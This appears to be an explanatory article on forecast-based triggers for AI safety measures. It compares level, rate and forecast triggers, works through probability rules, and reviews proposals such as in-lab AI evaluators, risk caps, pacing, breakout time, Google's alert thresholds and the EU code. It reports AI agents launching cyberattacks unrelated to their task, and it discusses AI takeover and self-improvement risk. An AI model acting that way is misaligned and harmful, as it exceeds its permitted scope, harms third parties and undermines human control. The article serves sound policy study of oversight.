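# Forecast-based triggers: acting on the projected time until AI reaches a dangerous capability

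## What a forecast-based trigger is and how it differs from acting on measurements

A forecast-based trigger is a rule that starts a safety measure when forecasters judge it likely enough that artificial intelligence will reach a dangerous capability within a set period. The measure might be a round of outside audits or pacing, which means deliberately moderating when companies develop AI above a given capability level, with a full pause as the extreme case. The measure begins before anyone has observed the capability, whereas under many existing proposals the safeguards depend on the results of testing a model.

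### Why measuring the capability may come too late

Forecasts are worth considering because protection takes time to build. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) writes that keeping a hostile state from stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) could take a lot of advance planning. When Karnofsky wrote, getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably was also an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution on any schedule. International agreements may take even longer. Anthropic notes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that countries needed decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind earlier arms treaties.

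*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates the delay using a model in which a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, while a regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe. Without any safety research, the risk from the most capable AI model in the scenario would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. With all computing power assigned to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Gan had no measurements of how productive safety research is and fitted the scenario to judgements in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 17.2 months indicates only the scale of the delay. Still, a regulator in that scenario who ordered the work only after measuring the final model would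 be well over a year late.

How much warning a rule needs depends heavily on what it triggers. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a simple pause today with essentially no further preparation, so a rule that triggers only an order to stop needs little warning. But the group also expects preparation to make pacing cheaper and more effective, and expects an agreement between countries to take longer than a domestic rule.

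Measurement also lags behind what AI can do. The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and the group worries that by the time people agree AI has reached it, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, adds that the dangerous change may happen in an ability nobody was testing. There is some evidence that tests are reaching their limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. Anthropic reported in February 2026, on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that its models had crossed its threshold for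 automated AI research. A forecast that extends the same test scores has the same problem, although a forecaster can also use other evidence.

### Three kinds of trigger

A critical capability is a defined AI ability, such as fully automating AI research, that makes severe harm possible without new safeguards. All the rules below refer to a capability of this kind. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a close equivalent in its "Critical Capability Levels", and Karnofsky's "tripwire capabilities" are much the same. The crossing date is the date on which the first AI system with the critical capability exists. That system will probably be unreleased. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate this moment from deployment and from wider social effects because a dangerous capability can matter well before the public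 can use it.

A level trigger fires when a measured capability reaches a set value. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an early level-trigger design in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests, and other developers pause related work once notified. Most if-then commitments in company safety frameworks are also level triggers.

A rate trigger acts when measured progress exceeds a set speed. Anthropic has one such threshold, which a model meets if it compresses two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research can be met by either a level of capability or a rate of progress. It is met if AI can do all the work of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically by any mechanism.

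A forecast trigger fires when the forecast probability of reaching the critical capability within the warning horizon passes a set value. The warning horizon is the period ahead that the rule covers, for example 12 months, and the rule's designer chooses it. It is different from the lead time, which is the time between the trigger firing and the crossing date and can't be known until the crossing has happened.

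### One index under each rule

A hypothetical capability index stands at 60 today and rises 2 points a month, and the capability becomes dangerous at 100. Evaluators measure the index without error, and the forecaster assumes it will keep rising at the latest rate. The index reaches 100 in month 20.

A level trigger at 100 fires in month 20, when AI reaches the dangerous level, so it gives no lead time. A rate trigger at 3 points a month never fires, because the index rises only 2 points a month. A forecast trigger with a 12-month warning horizon fires once the index is projected to reach 100 within 12 months. At 2 points a month, the index is then 24 points short, so the trigger fires at 76, in month 8, and gives a year of lead time.

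Now suppose progress doubles to 4 points a month in month 10, when the index is at 80. The remaining 20 points then take five months, so the crossing moves up to month 15. The level trigger still gives no warning. The rate trigger fires when progress speeds up and gives five months. The forecast trigger had already fired in month 8, when the projected crossing was 12 months away, but it gives only seven months of warning because the forecaster did not know then that progress was about to double.

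A sensible level trigger would be set below the danger point, for example at 76, and would need no forecast. On the steady path, this rule gives the same lead time as the forecast-based trigger. The lead times also match if the speed changes after both triggers have fired, but they differ if it changes earlier. The table gives the lead time in months for each rule.

| Rule | Steady at 2 points a month | Doubles to 4 in month 10 | Doubles to 4 in month 5 | Halves to 1 in month 5 |
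|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level trigger at 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level trigger at 76 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 24 |
| Rate trigger at 3 points a month | never fires | 5 | 7.5 | never fires |
| Forecast trigger, 12-month horizon | 12 | 7 | 7.5 | 12 |

If the index rises r points a month, the forecast trigger fires when the index reaches 100 − 12r. That is 88 at 1 point a month, 76 at 2 points and 52 at 4 points. So a forecast trigger on this index is a level trigger whose level falls as progress speeds up. A trigger fixed at 76 fires a little late when progress accelerates early. When progress slows, it fires two years before the crossing, which could mean two years of burdensome restrictions when one would have been enough. Google makes a similar correction by hand. It sets alert thresholds ahead of its critical levels and may adjust them if faster progress makes the safety buffer too small.

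Changes of speed on this scale happen. One common measure of AI progress is the task time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Anthropic reports that this horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. Going from 12-hour tasks to 192-hour tasks takes four doublings, which is 28 months at the old pace and 16 at the new one, so a safety buffer sized for the old pace would have been a year shorter than planned.

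### The general rule

The index example assumed a single projected date. Real forecasts come as a spread of dates, and the general rule takes that into account. Act when

P(T ≤ t + H) ≥ p

where T is the crossing date, t is today, H is the warning horizon and p is the firing probability. In words: act as soon as the probability that the crossing comes within the next H months is at least p. Since T is unknown, the forecaster describes it with a probability distribution and revises that distribution as evidence arrives.

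People often put the idea more loosely, as "act when the median forecast is under a year away". The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks a crossing has a 50% chance of happening, so this is the general rule with H at 12 months and p at 50%. The rule includes no reason to prefer 50% over other values of p.

In the index example, the choice of p can change the lead time by more than a year. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that progress will run at 4 points a month, a 60% chance of 2 points and a 20% chance of 1 point, and keeps those odds as the index climbs. From today's 60, the index would reach 100 in 10, 20 or 40 months at those speeds, so the probability of a crossing within 12 months is 20%. A rule with p at 20% therefore fires today. With p at 50%, it fires at 76, where the probability rises to 80% because the middle speed would also bring a crossing within 12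 months. With p at 90%, it fires at 88. If progress then runs at 2 points a month, the three rules give 20, 12 and 6 months of lead time. *AI risk timelines 10% chance by year X should be the headline* (2026), a forum post, argues for the low end on the grounds that people who learned of a 10% chance of something catastrophic by a given year would start preparing for that year, whatever the median.

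The probability can come from three sources. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the task time horizon, until it reaches the critical level. In expert elicitation, AI researchers and other specialists give dates or probabilities, usually in a structured survey. Prediction markets let people trade contracts on whether an event will happen by a given date, and the price serves as the probability.

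The choice of forecaster can matter as much as the choice of p. In August 2026, median estimates for the arrival of the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030 within the AI Futures Project's team. If H were 12 months, p were 50% and nobody changed their forecast, the rule would trigger during 2026 under the earliest median and during 2029 under the latest.

### The objection that nobody can forecast AI

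Critics can fairly point to that spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that AI is hard to predict, that experts disagree about timelines by orders of magnitude, and that new capabilities can appear abruptly. A threshold on measured capability sets in advance who acts and how, without requiring anyone to predict when. Sarma and colleagues likewise want security measures to follow demonstrated capabilities, and they rate the robustness of specific timeline predictions as low.

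Forecasts also change for reasons that have little to do with AI itself. In an early 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that one of its forecasters had moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months, partly because of a switch to a new version of METR's task measurements. That revision is larger than a 12-month warning horizon, so a rule based on this forecast alone could go from far from triggering to nearly triggering in a single quarter.

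This seems to be a strong argument against trusting any particular date, but a weaker one for doing without forecasts. A level trigger avoids prediction completely only if the response needs no preparation. If its designer sets it below the danger point to gain time, the size of the gap depends on a guess about speed. The level of 76 in the example allows for 12 months at 2 points a month. That guess is also a forecast, but nobody updates it. Sarma and colleagues themselves advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which requires consulting forecasts. They also worry that people struggle to specify thresholds in advance and dispute what a crossing means when it happens, but that problem applies to every kind of automatic trigger.

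A forecast trigger adds the risk of a false alarm, in which it fires but no crossing follows within the horizon. It can also miss, failing to fire before a crossing. A level trigger at the danger point mostly avoids false alarms, but it never gives any warning. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

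### What a designer has to decide

Parts of such a rule already exist in company frameworks and in proposals like Abaluck's, which calls for forecasts 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. A designer first has to choose H and p, which together determine how much warning the rule aims for and how many false alarms are acceptable. The next choice is the source of the probability: a fitted trend, a panel of people, a market, AI systems trained to forecast, or some mixture. Before giving any of these legal force, the designer would want to know how accurately each has forecast AI questions that now have answers.

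The wording of the forecast question is probably just as important, though less obviously so. If forecasters expect the rule to work, they will expect it to delay the dangerous capability, and their honest probability will fall just when the rule should take effect. Abaluck therefore asks for conditional forecasts, which here estimate what happens if research and development continue as planned. Companies with money at stake may also try to influence the forecast, so the rule needs defences against that. Its designers can learn from other fields that have acted on forecasts for longer.

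Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A forecast trigger also needs a backstop, which is a second trigger, usually based on the measured capability level, that takes effect if the forecast trigger has failed.

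## AI rules and proposals that already rely on forecasts

None of the designs below specifies every part of a forecast trigger, but each supplies some, and a rule-writer can combine them.

Abaluck proposes putting AI evaluators inside every leading laboratory. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on forecast risk and separately discussed when pacing should begin. A proposal from September 2026 uses the idea of "breakout time" from nuclear arms control. Google already uses alert thresholds. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires companies that sign it to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. Signing helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

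| Design | What the forecast covers | Who makes it | What follows | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluators in laboratories | Dangerous events within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months | AI systems run by an agency or its contractor | A pause and a human audit | The firing probability |
| Cap on forecast risk | The risk from a company's operations over a coming period | Third-party assessors | The company must stay under the cap | The final level of the cap |
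| Pacing near the Automated Coder | The arrival of the Automated Coder | Nobody named | Aggressive pacing | How near is near enough |
| Breakout time | How fast a determined team could reach dangerous AI | Nobody named | Tighter limits on models or chips | The method and the confidence required |
| Google's alert thresholds | Whether a critical level may arrive before the next assessment | Google | A closer assessment and a response plan | The numerical levels and the time between assessments |
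| EU code | When a company's models will exceed the next risk tier | The company | Nothing | Any action |

### AI evaluators inside the laboratories

Abaluck's proposal is the most detailed. A government agency, or a contractor working for it, would run several forecasting systems built on leading AI models. These evaluators could read but not change a laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently forecast the probability of events such as an AI-enabled biological disaster or recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. To protect commercial secrets, the evaluators would run on machines with no outside network access. They would release only their probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator.

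If the probabilities were too high, the regulator would pause the development of more advanced models and auditors would investigate. Companies above a certain size would also need permission for any training run or release whose forecast risk exceeded a set level, so the rule could stop one project without halting the whole company. Abaluck wants proven human forecasters to supplement the evaluators until AI forecasts match theirs.

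A forecast with these consequences has to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. Abaluck lists five things every forecast must specify and applies them to a biological disaster. The right-hand column below is a hypothetical version for automated AI research, using a definition close to Google's critical level for that ability.

| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's biological example | A version for automated AI research |
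|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives general access to GPT-7 before June 1, 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | A named company continues its planned research with no new restrictions |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | AI can do all the work of any of the company's AI research teams at similar cost |
| Deadline | June 1, 2029 | 12 months after the forecast |
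| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world | Any system the company has trained, released or not |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a necessary or substantial cause | The AI does the work without help from human researchers |

The automated-research version is harder to settle because it requires an agreed test of whether AI can do "all the work" of a research team, and someone with the authority to judge the result. Investigators can count deaths, although proving that GPT-7 contributed to them might take a long time. Abaluck would also use the five-part format for more frequent events, such as model release dates and minor security incidents, so regulators could check the evaluators' accuracy without waiting for a catastrophe.

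The biological example uses a forecast of harm, whereas the general rule in the previous section uses a forecast of capability. This affects how high the probability should be before the trigger fires. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI reaches a critical capability within 12 months, and a 5% chance that reaching it would cause a catastrophe in the same period. A capability trigger set at 50% would fire, but a harm trigger set at 10% would not, because the probability of catastrophe by this route is only 3%.

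Abaluck leaves the probability that would set off the trigger for separate analysis. The proposal's only figure is an example of a clearly unacceptable risk, a greater than 10% chance of an extinction event within a year, which would call for immediate action. Abaluck also suggests that the headline number could be the highest of the separate risks on the dashboard, but this could understate the danger. With three independent risks of 6% each, the highest is 6%, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 17%.

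The proposal also includes a rule for ending the pause, which many designs lack. Development resumes once the forecast risk *given resumption* has fallen for a fixed period. This rule works better with forecasts of harm than with forecasts of capability. In the index example from the previous section, suppose a regulator pauses development at 76, when the index is rising 2 points a month and is 12 months from the danger point. After a year's pause, the index is still at 76, and still 12 months from the danger point if work resumes at the old speed. The pause would never end unless the company agreed to resume more slowly.

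The forecast risk of harm can fall during a pause because safety research and better security make harm less likely if AI reaches the dangerous capability. The risk can also rise if unused computing power builds up. The AI Futures Project warns that this could happen during an international agreement and lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

### A cap on forecast risk

In the AI Futures Project's ideal regime, the government would set a maximum level of risk for each company. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from the company's operations over a specific future period. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The group argues that assessors must estimate risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure after it happens.

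The group gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk a month. In this example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and think regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Full-speed development from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task takes 18 months. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%, close to the 40% target.

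Over 12 months, the same three companies would create a total risk of about 30%, three times the level at which Abaluck thinks immediate action is clearly necessary. The figures are not strictly comparable, because an AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, and the AI Futures Project chose its example to reflect what the US might achieve alone. The group itself calls the cap enormously high. Even so, two regulators who accept the same forecast could disagree completely about whether to act on it.

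Unlike a simple order to slow down, a risk cap lets a company comply by making its work safer. For example, the company could choose a less efficient type of model whose reasoning is easier for people to check. But the cap depends on the assessors' judgement, and companies would pressure the assessors. A government could also use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks limits on computing power would be harder to abuse in this way, since they apply equally to every company and leave less room for interpretation.

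A cap also requires numerical risk estimates. METR already publishes risk assessments based on access that companies grant voluntarily, but the AI Futures Project points out that METR's report contains no such estimates.

### Deciding when to start pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. A day later it had 1,224 signatories, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). By early August it had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

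The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The request does not specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or on what evidence.

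The AI Futures Project gave a partial answer about a week later. It is confident that aggressive pacing should start roughly when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, which it describes as the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. One version of aggressive pacing would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving their models' capabilities.

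The group adds that if the Automated Coder is very near, aggressive pacing should start immediately. This is a forecast trigger, though the group does not define "very near". Some members think starting today would clearly be good in expectation, while others consider it neutral or only weakly good. They attribute part of this disagreement to their different forecasts of when the Automated Coder will arrive, with medians from 2027 to 2030.

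A better forecast would not settle the rest of the disagreement. Early pacing delays the Automated Coder but does less to lengthen the period of rapid progress that follows. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether more of the risk comes before the Automated Coder or after it.

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped development. If the US stopped because of a forecast that was two years too early, it could lose its lead before the most dangerous period began. But American companies could use the time to improve their security, which would make their models harder to steal and might preserve more of the lead.

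Waiting for the Automated Coder is also risky, because the government might change its mind in the meantime. Everyone in the group supports trying moderate pacing immediately, partly so that officials and companies learn how to do it. The group thinks the pilot with the greatest direct benefit is to require companies to devote 5–20% of their computing power to safety research. A rule-writer could turn this into two triggers, one that fires at a low forecast probability for light measures and another that fires at a higher probability for more burdensome ones.

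Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter but wanted to start sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to slow down immediately, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

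This argument relies on a forecast, but Amodei's plan has no forecast trigger. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which is to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The other steps, coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on other people agreeing. Amodei made one decision for one set of circumstances, so rule-writers get little guidance on how distant the danger would have to be for development to continue at full speed.

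### Keeping danger a set time away

Breakout time is the time a country would need to build a nuclear weapon if it abandoned its agreed limits. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The September 2026 proposal applies the idea to AI. It would cap how capable models can be, so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from that cap would still need a set amount of time to reach gravely dangerous capabilities. These include AI that can improve itself without people and AI that can help someone carry out a biological attack.

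The proposal measures the safety margin in time because AI speeds up AI research. Going from 80% to 100% of a dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. A model at 80% might itself be harmless, but there could be too little time left to catch a company or country secretly building a more dangerous one.

The proposal recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years, much of which is an allowance for error. The aim is to be confident that the true figure is at least one year, which should give slow-moving institutions time to respond. If the forecast is three times too long, a target of three years still leaves one year, while a target of one year leaves only four months. One way to use an unreliable forecast, then, is to decide how much time the response needs and multiply it by the largest error that seems plausible.

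The author thinks the rule would already require companies to give up some existing models, because AI capable of full self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace. The author's instinct is to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

Even that might not achieve the target. Anyone can download the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones, and nobody can recall them. Adding that gap to the estimate of one to two years gives a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months. This would meet a two-year target only if progress were towards the slower end of the range, and it would never meet a three-year target. The overseers would also need to limit how many advanced chips any group could hold, which would slow progress from any starting point. They could tighten the limits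 later if someone leaked a more efficient training method.

The proposal does not specify who makes the forecast, how to estimate the breakout time or how certain the estimate must be. Its figures are the author's judgements. But the forecast it uses remains meaningful during a pause. If everyone respects the pause, nobody reaches the dangerous capability, so an ordinary forecast of the crossing date moves far into the future, even though a determined cheat might still need little time to reach the capability.

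### Google's alert thresholds

Google already uses a simple forecast trigger in its safety framework. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that crosses the threshold may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before Google's next full assessment. The threshold can reflect test results, expert opinion and other evidence.

After an alert, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, involving outside experts if needed. Most plans will include stronger security or safeguards on the model's use. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may change the alert threshold instead. That is sensible after a false alarm, but it also lets Google change the threshold after a model has reached it, and the framework does not require anyone outside the company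 to approve the change.

The public framework does not specify numerical alert thresholds, a firing probability, or a fixed number of months between assessments. Google conducts a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and again if a later version is different enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The warning horizon therefore depends on how often Google releases substantially better models.

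The time between assessments affects how much warning an alert can give. Suppose a company tests its models every four months while the index from the previous section rises 2 points a month towards danger at 100. The index gains 8 points between tests, so an alert threshold of 92 ensures an alert before the index reaches 100, but it may leave almost no lead time. A score of 91 sets off no alert, and by the next test the index is at 99, about two weeks from danger.

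To guarantee a lead time of L months with tests every g months, the company needs a threshold of

100 − r(L + g)

where r is the number of points gained each month. For 12 months of warning with tests every four months, the threshold is 100 − 2 × 16, or 68. The warning horizon has to cover the lead time and the gap between tests.

Google describes its thresholds as "marginally" earlier than the critical levels, so they seem designed to avoid missing when a model crosses a critical level rather than to give Google months to prepare. That may be enough for safeguards that Google can switch on quickly. It looks less adequate for automated AI research, where Google recommends exceptional security for the model's weights and believes the whole industry needs to adopt it.

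### The EU's forecasting duty

Measure 1.1 of the EU code's safety and security chapter requires each company that signs the code to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has already reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

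The code requires companies to describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, but the estimate does not trigger any action, such as starting work when the forecast date comes within a set distance. A regulator could turn this duty into a forecast trigger by adding a warning horizon, a firing probability and a measure.

The public may never see the estimates, because the code requires signatories to publish only summaries of the full frameworks they give the EU's AI Office, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Google has signed the code, but its public framework gives no date or probability for reaching any of its critical levels.

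To use the estimates, a regulator would also need them in a more precise form. Suppose a company is 80% confident that it will exceed the next tier between 9 and 24 months from now, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. If every month in the range is equally likely, the probability of exceeding the tier within 12 months is 26%. If almost all the probability within the range falls in its first three months, the figure is close to 90%. A rule that fires at a probability of 50% would fire only in the second case, although the company would report the same range in both. It would be better to ask companies directly for the probability of exceeding the tier within the warning horizon.

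Each estimate also covers only one company, but the crossing date depends on whichever company gets there first. If three companies each have a 20% chance of crossing within a year, the chance that at least one does is 49% if their outcomes are independent, and as low as 20% if they would all succeed or fail together. Someone has to combine the forecasts, but the code does not assign that job to anyone.

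### Proposals that avoid a forecast

Other proposals for pacing, such as that of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, act only when a threshold has been exceeded. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) included pacing among five principles for legislation in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises that principle as capability thresholds that would block the training or release of models unless safety and security improved to match.

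One proposal would have the US commit in advance to a one-month pause at a chosen point and use the month to hold an international convention. The pause is meant to come before there is a serious risk of an AI takeover, but late enough for it to be clear that extremely rapid progress may be near. As with any level trigger set early, choosing that point still requires a forecast.

A standing delay does not need a trigger. Amodei's principles include a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build better ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

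Such a delay has a larger effect the more a new model speeds up AI research. A company loses little by waiting to use a model that makes research only 5% faster, but if the model doubles the speed of research, the company goes without that doubling for the whole waiting period. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the policy, since they would expect it to have little effect.

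This delay is a serious alternative to a forecast trigger for slowing AI research. It is less useful for measures that need preparation, such as protecting model weights from a hostile state, because it doesn't indicate when to start preparing. Choosing its length also requires a judgement about the future. Two weeks and nine months are both defensible, depending on how quickly AI could become dangerous once it starts improving itself.

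## Choosing the warning horizon and the firing probability

The warning horizon, H, has to be long enough for people to put safeguards in place, so a designer can estimate it by adding up the delays involved. The firing probability, p, depends on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. Choosing p is harder, because someone has to put a value on the harm that the safeguards would prevent.

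### Adding up the delays

Safeguards differ in how long they take, so each one needs its own budget. The table works through two, in months, with hypothetical figures.

| Step | Outside audits and monitoring of AI used inside companies | Protecting model weights from a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lag | 2 | 2 |
| A second group confirms the forecast | 1 | 1 |
| Officials decide | 1 | 1 |
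| Legal order and appeals | 1 | 2 |
| Building the safeguard | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 8 | 24 |
| Total plus half again for forecast error | 12 | 36 |

Some of these steps can overlap. If companies start building while their lawyers are still contesting the order, the months spent on the legal challenge don't add to the total.

Evaluation lag is the delay between AI gaining an ability and tests revealing it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model it by ranking tests according to the level of danger each can reveal. Evaluators take the highest level that any test reveals as their estimate, which can be too low but never too high. If the tests have sensitivity r(u) at level u, and AI has passed a threshold y* and reached level y, the chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is

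exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the tests for the capability index in the first section have a constant sensitivity of 0.25 per point, the estimate is 4 points too low on average. At 2 points a month, the projected crossing and any forecast trigger that relies on the index are both two months late. If evaluators have no working tests for the 10 points just below AI's true level, the lag grows by another five months. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests for much more dangerous abilities and tests close to the current estimate, which limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

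The last row of the table allows for forecast error. If AI progresses 1.5 times as fast as forecast, a crossing projected for 12 months away arrives in eight, just as the audits are ready. Growth in the task time horizon recently sped up by a factor of 1.75, and allowing for that would require a warning horizon of 14 months. A margin like this suits a forecast that gives a single date. A probability distribution should already include the chance of faster progress, so the margin needs to cover only the forecasters' overconfidence, and a larger one would count the same risk twice.

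A 36-month horizon hardly works as a trigger. Anyone on the AI Futures Project's team whose median for the Automated Coder falls before late 2029 already sees at least a 50% chance of it within 36 months, so the rule would fire immediately for almost any sensible p. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years from being able to do so. For protection against hostile states, starting work now seems better than writing a trigger.

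International measures need more lead time too. The AI Futures Project points out that it would be harder for the US and China to agree on outside auditors than for the US government to pick its own. Countries that had made no preparations might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while. So a government that runs out of lead time may still be able to act, but with a cruder and more expensive measure.

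### How long safety research takes

The building row in the budget covers only safeguards that engineers already know how to build. They may not know how to build safeguards against AI that pursues goals its developers never intended, so the budget for those safeguards has to include research.

Gan models this case. The scenario covers the 18 months of full-speed development after the Automated Coder. Gan allows every milestone to arrive up to 12 months late, about the time a rival would need to catch up, so the laboratory has at most 30 months. That is enough time for the minimum of 17.2 months of safety research, although development would get no computing power during that research.

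The 17.2 months come from a formula for the monthly hazard, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe in a month:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and speed is how fast F is rising. The first term is the danger of running a model that capable, and the second is the danger of moving on to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. S has to reach about 4.05 to bring the final model under the cap. With all computing power on safety, S grows by about 0.236 a month, so this takes about 17.2 months (4.05 / 0.236).

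Gan's model assumes diminishing returns to computing power, so a laboratory that raises safety's share from the usual 5% to 100% learns only 2.7 times as fast. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that the laboratory obeys the rule, and that lessons learned on today's AI models protect equally well against later ones.

Under these assumptions, one workable plan is for the laboratory to stop development for a year, put everything into safety, and then follow the development path it would have taken without the pause. By then it has four times the computing power, so the same research takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. This plan stays within both the risk cap and the 12-month limit as long as the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times Gan's fitted value. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared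 with 75% at full speed, but customers get no service for 30 months.

If safety research is less productive than 0.57 times the fitted value, no plan can keep both promises. At half the fitted value, even the minimum is 34 months. Extending Gan's arithmetic to the period before the Automated Coder implies that the laboratory would have to start putting all its computing power into safety at least four months before the Automated Coder arrives. For a trigger meant to start this research, H would have to cover those four months as well as the time for official decisions. At the fitted value, the research can begin when the Automated Coder arrives, so H only has to cover the official steps.

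Losing knowledge as models change would also lengthen the budget. If half of the knowledge is lost by the end of the scenario, the stop-and-repeat plan needs research productivity to be higher than the fitted value.

The estimate of the danger matters just as much. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are 5 to 10%, far below the 75% in the scenario. If the full-speed risk is 10%, with the same cap and research productivity, the minimum falls from 17 months to about six. A designer can't get a reliable H from this model until someone measures how much safety research reduces risk. But the model shows that a 12-month horizon, which looks generous for an audit, could be far too short for research.

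### Acting when the expected loss exceeds the cost

Weather forecasters have a simple method for choosing p, called the cost-loss rule. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, derive it for someone deciding whether to cancel an outdoor event. Cancelling costs C whatever the weather does. Going ahead costs nothing in good weather and L in bad weather, so the expected loss is pL, where p is the probability of bad weather. Cancelling is the better choice when pL is greater than C, or

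p > C / L.

For an AI trigger, C is the cost of the safety measure and L is the loss it would avoid. If the measure costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 10, the rule should fire once the forecast probability reaches 10%. At exactly 10% the rule only breaks even, because ten firings cost 10 in total and on average prevent one loss of 10. The other nine are false alarms, even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

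Now suppose the forecast for the crossing date follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This shape rules out negative times and allows for very long delays. Let the median be 24 months and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.6, which puts 80% of the probability between about 11 and 52 months. The probability of a crossing within 12 months is

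Φ((ln 12 − ln 24) / 0.6) = Φ(−1.16) ≈ 12%

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Since 12% is more than 10%, the rule fires, although the median is still two years away.

The table gives the median forecast, in months from now, at which a rule with a 12-month horizon fires.

| Firing probability | Log standard deviation 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 32 | 53 |
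| 10% | 18 | 26 | 38 |
| 20% | 15 | 20 | 26 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 12 |

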